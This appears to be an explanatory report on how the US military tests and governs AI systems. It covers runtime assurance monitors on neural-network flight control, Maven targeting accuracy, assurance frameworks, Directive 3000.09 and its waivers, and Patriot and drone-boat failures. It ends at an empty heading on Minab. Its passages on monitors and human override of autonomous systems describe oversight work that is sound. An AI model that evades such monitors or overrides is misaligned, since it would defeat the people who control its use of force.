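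In five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, the team ran 14 test scenarios with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The software kept the aircraft within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. As with the 14 bombs dropped on Iran, 14 successes are too few to show high reliability, but they are stronger evidence than 14 ordinary tests because the pilot was looking for failures. They are weaker evidence about how well the software would limit an aircraft flown by AI, because a person was flying. The software treats commands from a person and a network alike, but a network might produce a sequence of commands that no test pilot would think of.

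*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in control of a simulated X-62A. The researchers had to tune their safety software to keep the aircraft within its limits, and they said that designing backup controllers for the method still needed significant research. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) set out the precautions for a flight test in which a network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. The team would plan every scenario in advance and simulate it first, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time.

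A human backup can also take over too early. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, describes a DARPA program on AI for air combat in which test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Adjusting a formula cannot fix this problem.

Runtime assurance also needs a condition that simple code can calculate and a safe fallback. An altitude floor has both. Holding fire is usually a safe fallback for the missile, but simple code cannot calculate whether the target is a civilian truck, because recognizing the truck is the task the engineers gave the network. The monitor can still check that the drone is inside an approved area and that an operator's approval is less than 30 seconds old. The method therefore helps much more with flying than with choosing targets.

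It also fits awkwardly into MIL-STD-882E. For a catastrophic hazard, the index is 1 with or without an independent monitor, so the contractor still has to analyze the code, but a neural network's code gives little information about how the network behaves.

### Comparing the software with people

Most of the evidence on software for choosing targets is statistical. Testers run the software on pictures with known answers and compare its score with that of trained people. In the best-known figures on Maven, analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and the software about 60%.

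Those figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reprints the article's opening, which describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The comparison measured how well people and software recognized one kind of object, which is only part of choosing a target. It also left out how often each mistook something else for a tank, which matters a great deal when tanks are rare. If a day's images contain 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks, software that finds 60% of the tanks will flag 60. If it also mistakes 2% of the other 9,900 objects for tanks, it will flag another 198, so fewer than one alert in four will be a real tank.

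Analysts who check those 258 alerts and recognize 84% of the tanks among them will confirm about 50. If they had examined all 10,000 objects themselves, they would have found 84, but they would have had to look at nearly 40 times as many objects. Software that does worse than a person can therefore still be useful when there are too few people to examine everything. The army unit seems to have been in that position. Probasco reports that its targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This gain in efficiency does not show that the targets were right.

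Newer public figures mostly measure volume. Officials said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson found that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the department added language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). The 60% figure is probably out of date, because developers update the algorithms often and computer vision has improved quickly, but counts of targets cannot replace it.

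Observers disagree about how the speed has affected human checking. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, people can validate the labels the software assigns, and the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigor. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people made them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which supports Manson's worry. An analyst who scored 84% with time to look closely may do worse at that pace, so a fair comparison would time both the people and the software as they work in the field.

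An average can also hide a change for the worse. Suppose that snow covers the ground in 10% of the test pictures, and that engineers retrain the network:

| Version | Clear ground | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 62% | 42% | 60% |
| New | 69% | 29% | 65% |

A program office that sees only the average will approve the new version, and a unit in the Arctic will get one that works worse than the old one. Testers need enough pictures of each condition to report its results separately, and the formula for operational tests requires as many pictures of rare conditions as of common ones.

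Random testing also finds rare failures slowly. Litton and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School search for them in a simulator. Their program generates a batch of random scenarios, scores how close each comes to the border between success and failure, and generates the next batch around the closest ones. In a trial on self-driving car software, they used the results to train a second model that predicts whether the car is behaving correctly. That model can serve as a monitor when nobody can write a rule for correct behavior by hand, but it is also a learned component, so it needs the same kind of checking as the one it monitors.

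Testers who search for failures have to correct the failure rate for how often each condition occurs in real flights. If snow falls on 1% of real flights, they might make half of the simulated flights snowy and find that the drone fails on 20% of those. Snow would then cause failures on 20% of 1%, or 0.2%, of real flights. Without this correction, the failure count reflects the testers' choice of scenarios more than the drone's reliability.

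### The 2025 assurance framework

None of these methods covers a whole system. In 2025 staff of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with colleagues from MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, proposed a way to combine them. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, build it on the assurance case. Their top claim is that within its defined scope the system will do its job without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. For the drone's camera and missile, the smaller claims and their evidence might look like this:

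| Part of the top claim | Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The network works in daylight without snow, and the drone warns the operator in other conditions | Records of the training photographs; tests of the warning |
| Job | It marks at least 80% of tanks within that scope | Accuracy on new photographs; trials with troops |
| Risks | The missile stays locked without an operator's approval | A proof or code analysis; the separate switch |
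| Risks | Painted patterns do not make the network mark a truck as a tank | Attacks by a red team |
| Life | Later versions meet all of these claims too | Tests after each retraining; monitoring in the field |

The scope claim is the most useful addition. Somebody has to write down and defend how well the test pictures match the battlefield, so a commander who wants to use the drone in snow can see that nobody has shown it works there.

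The framework has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, write the claims and decide what evidence would be enough. In the second, they test, repair and test again until the people responsible accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, they watch for *drift*, a gradual change in the system or its surroundings that makes its results worse. They also reassess the system at regular intervals and after any major change, which can include retraining.

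Kapusta and colleagues want one case because separate reviews can each approve a system and miss a danger that none of them covers. In their example, a security team tests the application for known weaknesses, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and neither considers that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. They also expect the framework to save time, since several offices could use the same test results, but they do not report trying it on a real program.

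The framework's weakness is that developers draw up the protocols by which others will judge their system. The framework does not require any particular level of accuracy or risk, prescribe test methods or specify who must do the tests. A hurried program could define a narrow scope, pass easily and then let the drone gradually be used more widely, although a careful one would let an independent tester choose the 80% figure and the pictures. The framework is a proposal in a paper and does not bind anyone, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply it.

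### Language models

Language models are harder to check with any of these methods, because their input can be anything a person might type. Their use is also spreading quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article about the department's chief AI officer, reports that GenAI.mil, the department's central AI portal, now offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

How far anyone can check such a model depends on the requirement. Take an intelligence officer who asks one to summarize 40 reports on an enemy brigade:

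| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every report that the summary cites exists, and every map reference in it appears in one of them | Ordinary code can check each summary |
| The model cannot send orders or delete files | Engineers can withhold the permissions, and prove that the software enforces this |
| The model answers factual questions correctly | Testers can measure it on questions with known answers |
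| Rewording a question does not change the answer | Testers can measure it on samples |
| The summary omits nothing that the commander needs | Experts have to judge samples, and may disagree |

Nobody has a formal specification for the last row, so no tool can prove it. The checks in the first row are easy to run, but a summary can pass them and still be wrong, for example by giving one battalion another's map reference. The National Academies committee describes such confident errors, called hallucinations, as either false statements or failures to take account of the material supplied.

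Ladner and colleagues include one set of problems that shows how far proof about language has progressed. Its designers wanted to guarantee that a filter would recognize a question such as "Are you a robot?" however a user phrased it. They generated many rewordings of each question, used an existing language model to convert each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The tools then had to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 weights, gave the right answer for every point in the box. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and it assumes that the conversion into numbers is reliable. It is useful for a filter in front of a large model but falls far short of a guarantee about the large model itself.

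Language models do best where something else can check their work. Vibecheck, a tool in the 2026 competition, took two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second out of 13 and settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organizers marked none of its answers as wrong. A year earlier, the National Academies committee had called it "irresponsible and ineffective" to rely on software that people had made by instructing a model without reading the code. Vibecheck shows that such software can be effective, at least when a dozen rival tools can expose its mistakes. An officer reading a language model's summary of 40 reports has no other summaries to check it against.

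The department relies on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, when a model does work that cannot be checked any other way. It began a pilot project with the company Scale AI in February 2024 to develop benchmarks for defense. The Federation of American Scientists memo says that the department still lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and that existing efforts are ad hoc and depend on vendors. The memo recommends that the department require benchmark results before it awards a contract, have its own staff attack the models, and test how well people and models work together, since a team does not always do better than its best member.

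The memo also calls for repeated tests after deployment, but says experts have not agreed on how often to run them. For a portal whose suppliers replace their models every few months, the department would do better to rerun its benchmarks after each change than to test once a year. It would also help to keep some of the questions secret, so that a new model cannot score well because the answers were in its training data.

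## Rules for fielding AI models and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has to decide whether troops may use weapons that depend on neural networks, even though nobody can yet prove that a network will identify the right target. For weapons that choose their own targets, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The department may build such weapons if senior officials approve them or an exemption applies. Shortly before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained that, contrary to what many people believe, the directive neither bans these weapons nor commits the department to keeping a "human in the loop".

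### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to versions of the armed drone and to some other systems.

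| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a truck, and the drone's missile steers itself to it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone finds and attacks trucks by itself, and an operator can abort | Autonomous, supervised | Yes |
| The same drone with no radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| A crewed ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, supervised, but exempt as a defense against objects | No |
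| The drone jams enemy radars by itself | Autonomous, but exempt because it uses no lethal or physical force | No |
| Software marks possible targets for an analyst | Not a weapon | No |

The ship's gun is exempt because a missile may arrive before a sailor could approve each shot. DefenseScoop (2023) lists a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles, again only against objects.

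An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

A program that wants to avoid the review has a reason to call its weapon semi-autonomous, and the boundary is open to argument. A missile that locks on only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If an operator picks a truck on a certain road and three trucks are there when the drone arrives, the operator has chosen only the road, and the drone's neural network will choose which truck to attack. Tan (2026), in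 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the definitions updated.

The last row of the table matters most in current practice. Maven recommends targets and leaves the attack to people, so the directive's review does not apply to it. An analyst who has about a minute to check each recommendation may add little judgment, but the rule depends on who selects the target, regardless of how carefully they do it.

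### What the testing must show

The testing rules are broader than the review. They cover semi-autonomous weapons too, and they require rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. Together with training and tactics, this work has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
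- finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator again;
- be robust enough to keep unintended attacks and loss of control unlikely, and to limit the harm if they happen.

A drone with a broken geofence would fail the directive's requirement on geographic area, but the directive lets testers choose their own methods, so whether they noticed the failure would depend on the methods they chose.

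It also sets no figure for "sufficient", so one panel could accept 29 flights without a failure while another required 299. When the Department of Defense announced the rewrite, it listed demonstrated reliability under realistic conditions among the requirements, but gave no number there either. A single figure for both a ship's gun and a truck-hunting drone would make little sense, but the panel could set a figure for each weapon before its trials start.

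After operational testing, any change to the weapon requires regression tests to show that its safety features still work. Testers must also look for new operating states, such as a new search mode, and the weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state. This wording suits ordinary software better than a neural network. Retraining could make the network worse on snow without giving the drone a new mode, and the program's managers could argue that the drone's operating states had not changed.

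### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between functions of one weapon. It also distinguished judgment from manual control. On that reading, a commander who sends the drone over one valley for one hour, knowing that only enemy vehicles are there, may have exercised enough judgment even though nobody approves the individual attacks.

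Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the rewrite missed a chance to clarify the phrase. Its flexibility is justified because a rule requiring approval for each shot would make the ship's gun useless. But a panel can hardly reject a weapon for failing a standard that doesn't specify what it requires. A program could make the standard specific by stating what the operator must know and decide, and then testing that. For the drone, it might require operators to notice and abort at least 95% of attacks on wrong targets within ten seconds.

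The phrase may soon have to cover much less human involvement. In April 2026 the department approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It also raises the possibility of complete autonomy, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that department AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the doctrine's new chapter concerns future systems.

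### Waivers and the overdue revision

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A program that receives a waiver must still do the required testing, but no panel above it has to confirm that it did. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School criticized both this loophole and the process's lack of transparency. The department does not routinely publish its approvals or waivers, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has used either. But the fiscal 2025 defense act requires it to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

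In early June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

### The January strategy and the Barrier Removal Board

While the directive deals with weapons, the strategy Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 covers AI in every part of the department, from paperwork to combat. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, summarizes the strategy as a mandate for wartime speed built around seven "pace-setting projects", one of which is the GenAI.mil portal.

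Under the strategy, the department must arrange with AI suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), meeting this deadline must be a primary criterion in future purchases. Testers have only what remains of the 30 days after engineers install the model and officials approve its security.

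The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Holland & Knight's summary lists test and evaluation as a possible "blocker", along with authorizations to operate, contracting and hiring. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth called the Board a "SWAT team" and put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it. The Board can refer obstacles it cannot waive to the deputy secretary.

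"Non-statutory" means that no act of Congress imposes the requirement. The line falls roughly here:

| Requirement | Source | Can the Board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test before a major program leaves low-rate production | Act of Congress | No |
| Live-fire testing of major weapons | Act of Congress | No |
| A security program for military networks | Act of Congress | No |
| Most steps and paperwork for an ATO | Department instruction | Largely |
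| Operational testing of smaller programs | Mostly department policy | Largely |
| Software checks under MIL-STD-882E | Department policy and contracts | Apparently |
| Responsible-AI principles | Department memo | Yes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Unclear, since the directive has its own waiver procedure |

The law protects testing requirements most strongly for the largest purchases. The department buys much of its AI through smaller programs or as commercial services, where most testing rules are department policy and the Board can waive them. The law of war binds commanders whatever the Board decides, but the requirement to review whether a new weapon complies with that law comes from department policy.

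No waiver by the Board is on the public record, so its effect on testing is unknown. The clearest documented case of the same approach is Hegseth's separate memo on anti-drone systems, which he reissued in November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Besides limiting repeat safety reviews, the memo generally gives lawyers ten days for a legal review. According to the Pentagon announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials who refuse a request must send written reasons to a task force, and if an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. These rules would expose an official who is merely delaying a request, but they also make refusing more work, which is a bad incentive when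 the evidence is weak.

The Board's position creates a further problem because the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who oversees responsible AI, now belongs to the same under secretary's office. That officer must also send the under secretary monthly figures on how fast AI projects deploy. The under secretary is therefore responsible for the speed of AI deployment, hosts the Board that can waive AI tests, and supervises the staff who are supposed to urge caution. The operational test office is outside this arrangement, but it oversees only the programs on its list.

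### Presidential Memorandum 11

The president's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military and sets out four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it as a turn toward caution by an administration that began by cancelling AI rules. That reading is only partly right, because under the first pillar agencies must still eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment.

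The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memo defines each term. Robustness is the most demanding requirement because a system must maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions. A team that had shown only that the drone's camera works in daylight without snow would not meet it. However, testers cannot try every unintended condition, and the memo does not specify how much performance a system may lose.

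The same pillar forbids arrangements that would let a company disable a model that troops rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. The clause followed the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. It also helps with assurance, because earlier test results become doubtful if a supplier replaces the model without telling the government.

The memo requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but does not assign the job of carrying them out. It gives officials 120 days to write things down:

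- The Secretary of Defense, working through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence must submit standard test methods.
- The same three officials must write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices.

It names nobody to run the tests, set a passing score or stop a deployment that fails, and it never mentions the operational test office. The NSA is a sensible choice for methods that deal with theft and attack, but it has less experience judging whether soldiers can use a targeting system well. Both documents were due in early October. The test methods may stay classified, so a lack of public information about them would not show that officials missed the deadline.

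The Barrier Removal Board could not exempt a model from all testing, because the memo is a presidential order and outranks a department strategy. The Board could still waive any particular test, because the memo does not list the tests it requires. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to write the memo's assurance rules into law and pay for independent evaluation, which would close part of this gap.

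### What the 2026 act already requires

Congress had dealt with some of the same questions in the fiscal 2026 defense act, six months before the memo.

| Provision | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Model assessment team | Write a department-wide method for assessing AI models | Team by June 1, 2026; method by June 1, 2027 |
| Sandbox task force | Set up shared environments where staff can experiment with AI and test it | Task force by April 1, 2026 |
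| AI Futures Steering Committee | Prepare a policy on advanced AI, including how to evaluate it, and forecast where the technology is going | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |
| AI security | Adopt a policy on protecting AI systems and a framework of security standards to mitigate risks from AI | Policy by mid-June 2026 |

The Institute for Law & AI notes that the steering committee consists mainly of the services' principal deputies and senior officials responsible for AI. The committee must consider systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the security framework.

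The public record does not show whether the department met the 2026 deadlines. The September instruction on software refers to a department guide to AI cybersecurity risks, so at least some of the security work has been documented.

The more important problem is that from January 2026 the department wanted new models in use within 30 days, but the standard method for assessing them is not due until June 2027. A supplier that releases a new model every four months will have released four by then. Program offices can test models in the meantime, but each will do it in its own way, so no one will be able to compare the results.

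### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, gives the best public view of what program offices do in practice. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. GAO examined ten parts of the department and one project from each, including AI agents and systems that recognize targets. Most had taken at least initial steps toward the department's responsible-AI principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

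KJZZ reports that the answers behind that summary were less reassuring. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four worked under requirements that did not align with the principles, and three were unsure about monitoring after deployment.

The survey shows that projects with these problems exist, but a sample of ten cannot establish how common they are. GAO selected the projects, and officials described their own work. Even if GAO had drawn the projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. Still, even one targeting system without monitoring would be a concern.

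The six that found risks may be in better shape than the other four, because good programs find risks. It would be useful to know whether the six reduced those risks before troops used the system. The answers about monitoring are easier to interpret, because an official in charge of a project should know whether it is monitored.

GAO's findings about the central office, the Responsible AI Division, do not depend on a sample. The division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during a reorganization. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that gap four parts of the department reported problems that more collaboration could have eased. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in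 the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but had carried out neither by October 22.

### Whether deployment has outrun evaluation

Hegseth argues that in a long race over military AI, the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the effects of systems that do not quite do what people intended. While troops wait for new tools to be approved, they work with older ones or none. A new model that officials have barely tested may also make fewer mistakes than one they approved a year ago.

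Faster approval gives troops newer models. If a supplier releases a better model every four months, the average age of the model troops are using will be the approval time plus two months.

| Approval time | Average age of the model in use |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 20 months |
| 3 months | 5 months |
| 1 month | 3 months |

Most of the benefit of faster fielding comes from ending delays of a year or more, which few people would defend. Cutting the last two months gains much less, and testers could do most of their work in that time. Fielding a model for drafting routine letters two months sooner may still be worthwhile. But an error in software that marks targets can kill someone, so an older model that people understand may be the better choice.

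Critics argue that the department cannot evaluate the systems it is already deploying. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported rapid growth in AI use, although adoption was still below 50%. In the same period, the department cut the operational test office and left most responsible-AI posts empty. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, since testing also teaches operators what a system cannot do.

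The critics are right about the current shortage, but it would cost little to fix. Suppose that 38 of the 378 uses run on the same language model, and that one expert needs a week to recheck each of them. Nine people could then recheck them all within 30 days of a new release. Three people would need about three months, by which time the next release would be almost due. The department could therefore meet a 30-day target for this kind of software and still test it carefully, provided that the staff and the test questions are ready beforehand. Nine people could not do the same for weapons, because adding staff would not shorten the drone's flights in real weather.

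### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House bill draws a similar line between office software and weapons. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, takes up the goal of deploying AI within 30 days of public availability. It applies only to central platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, not to software for a single weapon. The department would have to meet all existing testing rules, attack the models to find weaknesses, and keep a register of each version's performance. Unlike the January strategy, the section treats 30 days as an objective and does not list testing among the obstacles.

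Section 1513 would give the department a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The section's main addition, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* highlights, is coverage of software that recommends targets or influences decisions to use force. Systems like Maven would have to follow rules for approval, testing and human involvement, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. The section also calls for procedures to field systems quickly after a change to a model or its data. The department would not have to suspend anything while it wrote the new rules, and would report to Congress twice a year through 2032.

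The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill is more specific about weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would turn the directive's senior review into law, putting it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system chose each target. The department would keep a database of failures and near misses, and could not use AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

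The committee would also have the operational test office make sure these systems work against an enemy who adapts, a job the president's memo leaves unassigned. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might lack the staff to do this.

None of these proposals is law, and the act was still pending in early December. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on July 14 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes it needed, and the House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) forecasts that Senator Jack Reed will chair the Senate committee. Reed cowrote the bill that supplied most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons, so the proposals may return next year even if the current negotiations fail.

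## Failures in service and who answered for them

Two of the best-documented failures of US military software involve the Patriot, an Army air defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In Saudi Arabia in 1991, a Patriot battery did not fire when it should have, and in Iraq in 2003, batteries fired at friendly aircraft.

### Dhahran, 1991

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97. Army investigators concluded that a computer failure had disabled the Patriot system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains the failure.

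The Patriot battery's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the program converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, so its value for one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095.

After 100 hours the clock had counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error had grown to 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, or about 0.34 seconds. A Scud flying at 3,750 miles an hour travels about 570 metres in that time. GAO's estimate of the shift is larger, apparently because it assumed a faster missile.

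The radar tracked a missile only inside a small predicted area, called the range gate. Once the Scud was more than half a gate away from the predicted point, the system lost it.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate, per GAO | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 metres | Scud off center but still tracked |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 metres | Scud lost |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 metres | Scud lost |

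The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 why the clock error affected the prediction. An earlier update had given the program a more accurate way to convert the time, but programmers had not put it everywhere it was needed, so the program subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. The prediction depends on the difference between the two times, so if both had been wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors would have mostly cancelled out.

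The Army had evidence of the fault two weeks before the strike. Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move after a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf its batteries stayed in place and ran for days. On February 11, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so simple arithmetic would have shown that the system would fail at about 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not do that calculation because they assumed American crews were not running their batteries for so long.

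They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer reset the clock and took at most 90 seconds, but nobody had told the crew at Dhahran to do it every few hours. The corrected software arrived on February 26, the day after the strike.

The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using them, fearing that the recorders might shut the system down.

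The simplest way to catch the fault would have been to leave a battery running for a day and then feed it a simulated Scud. The Army ran an endurance test after the war. Testers who shared the designers' assumption would have switched the battery off after a few hours and seen nothing wrong. A proof that treated the stored value as exactly one tenth would also have missed the fault. A proof about the real 24-bit arithmetic could have succeeded only with a precondition such as "the system has run for less than 20 hours", which would have been the warning the crew needed. Safety analysis might not have covered the fault, since engineers usually treat a defensive weapon that fails to fire as ineffective, not hazardous.

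GAO did not name a person or company at fault.

### Friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the department, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

The Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Army had set the system up for heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow, so its operation was largely automatic. The Army had also trained operators "to trust the system's software".

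An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gave a related reason. The Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of every aircraft had weakened.

Ordinary operational trials would probably have missed the problem. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and by the formula for failure-free trials, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. But the department already had more direct evidence. The Board noted that the device friendly aircraft carried to identify themselves to the Patriot had performed badly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that the department had never found the resolve to repair it.

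Raytheon, the manufacturer, responded that the Board's report had confirmed that the system performed as designed, according to SpaceNews. That may well be true, but it does not answer the criticism that the design was unsuited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In the terms used for the geofence, this was a failure of validation, so proving that the software met its specification would not have helped.

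The Army's inspector general and the Air Force also investigated. The Board did not name anyone at fault in its public summary, and its full report is classified. The Board recommended giving operators more control and changing their training. About a decade later, DOT&E found that the training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

### Drone boats and drones in 2025

The more recent failures of autonomous boats and drones mostly happened in tests. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two Navy trials of small uncrewed boats, which the Navy was buying quickly and in large numbers. In one trial, off California, with boats from Saronic and BlackSea, one company's boat stalled, and while officials were working on the software glitch, the other company's boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated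 and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water unhurt.

Reuters's sources blamed software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other companies. Proving or testing each company's product separately would not cover the communication between them. For the tow, a physical switch that cuts the engine would have been a better safeguard than any software analysis.

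The Navy paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had stopped responding in a Navy exercise that May, and that sailors had warned that people could die if the problems continued. The same month, Reuters reported that two of the company's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests in Florida. Anduril said that failures in testing are a normal part of developing weapons quickly, and pointed to many successful tests.

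Anduril's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Nobody died, and the trials served their purpose by exposing faults before the boats and drones were used in combat. But the accounts do not show whether the services repeated the failed tests on the corrected versions before buying more. The pause in the L3Harris contract is the clearest penalty in any of these cases. The Navy could impose it because it had seen the failure itself and still had money to withhold.

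### The school at Minab

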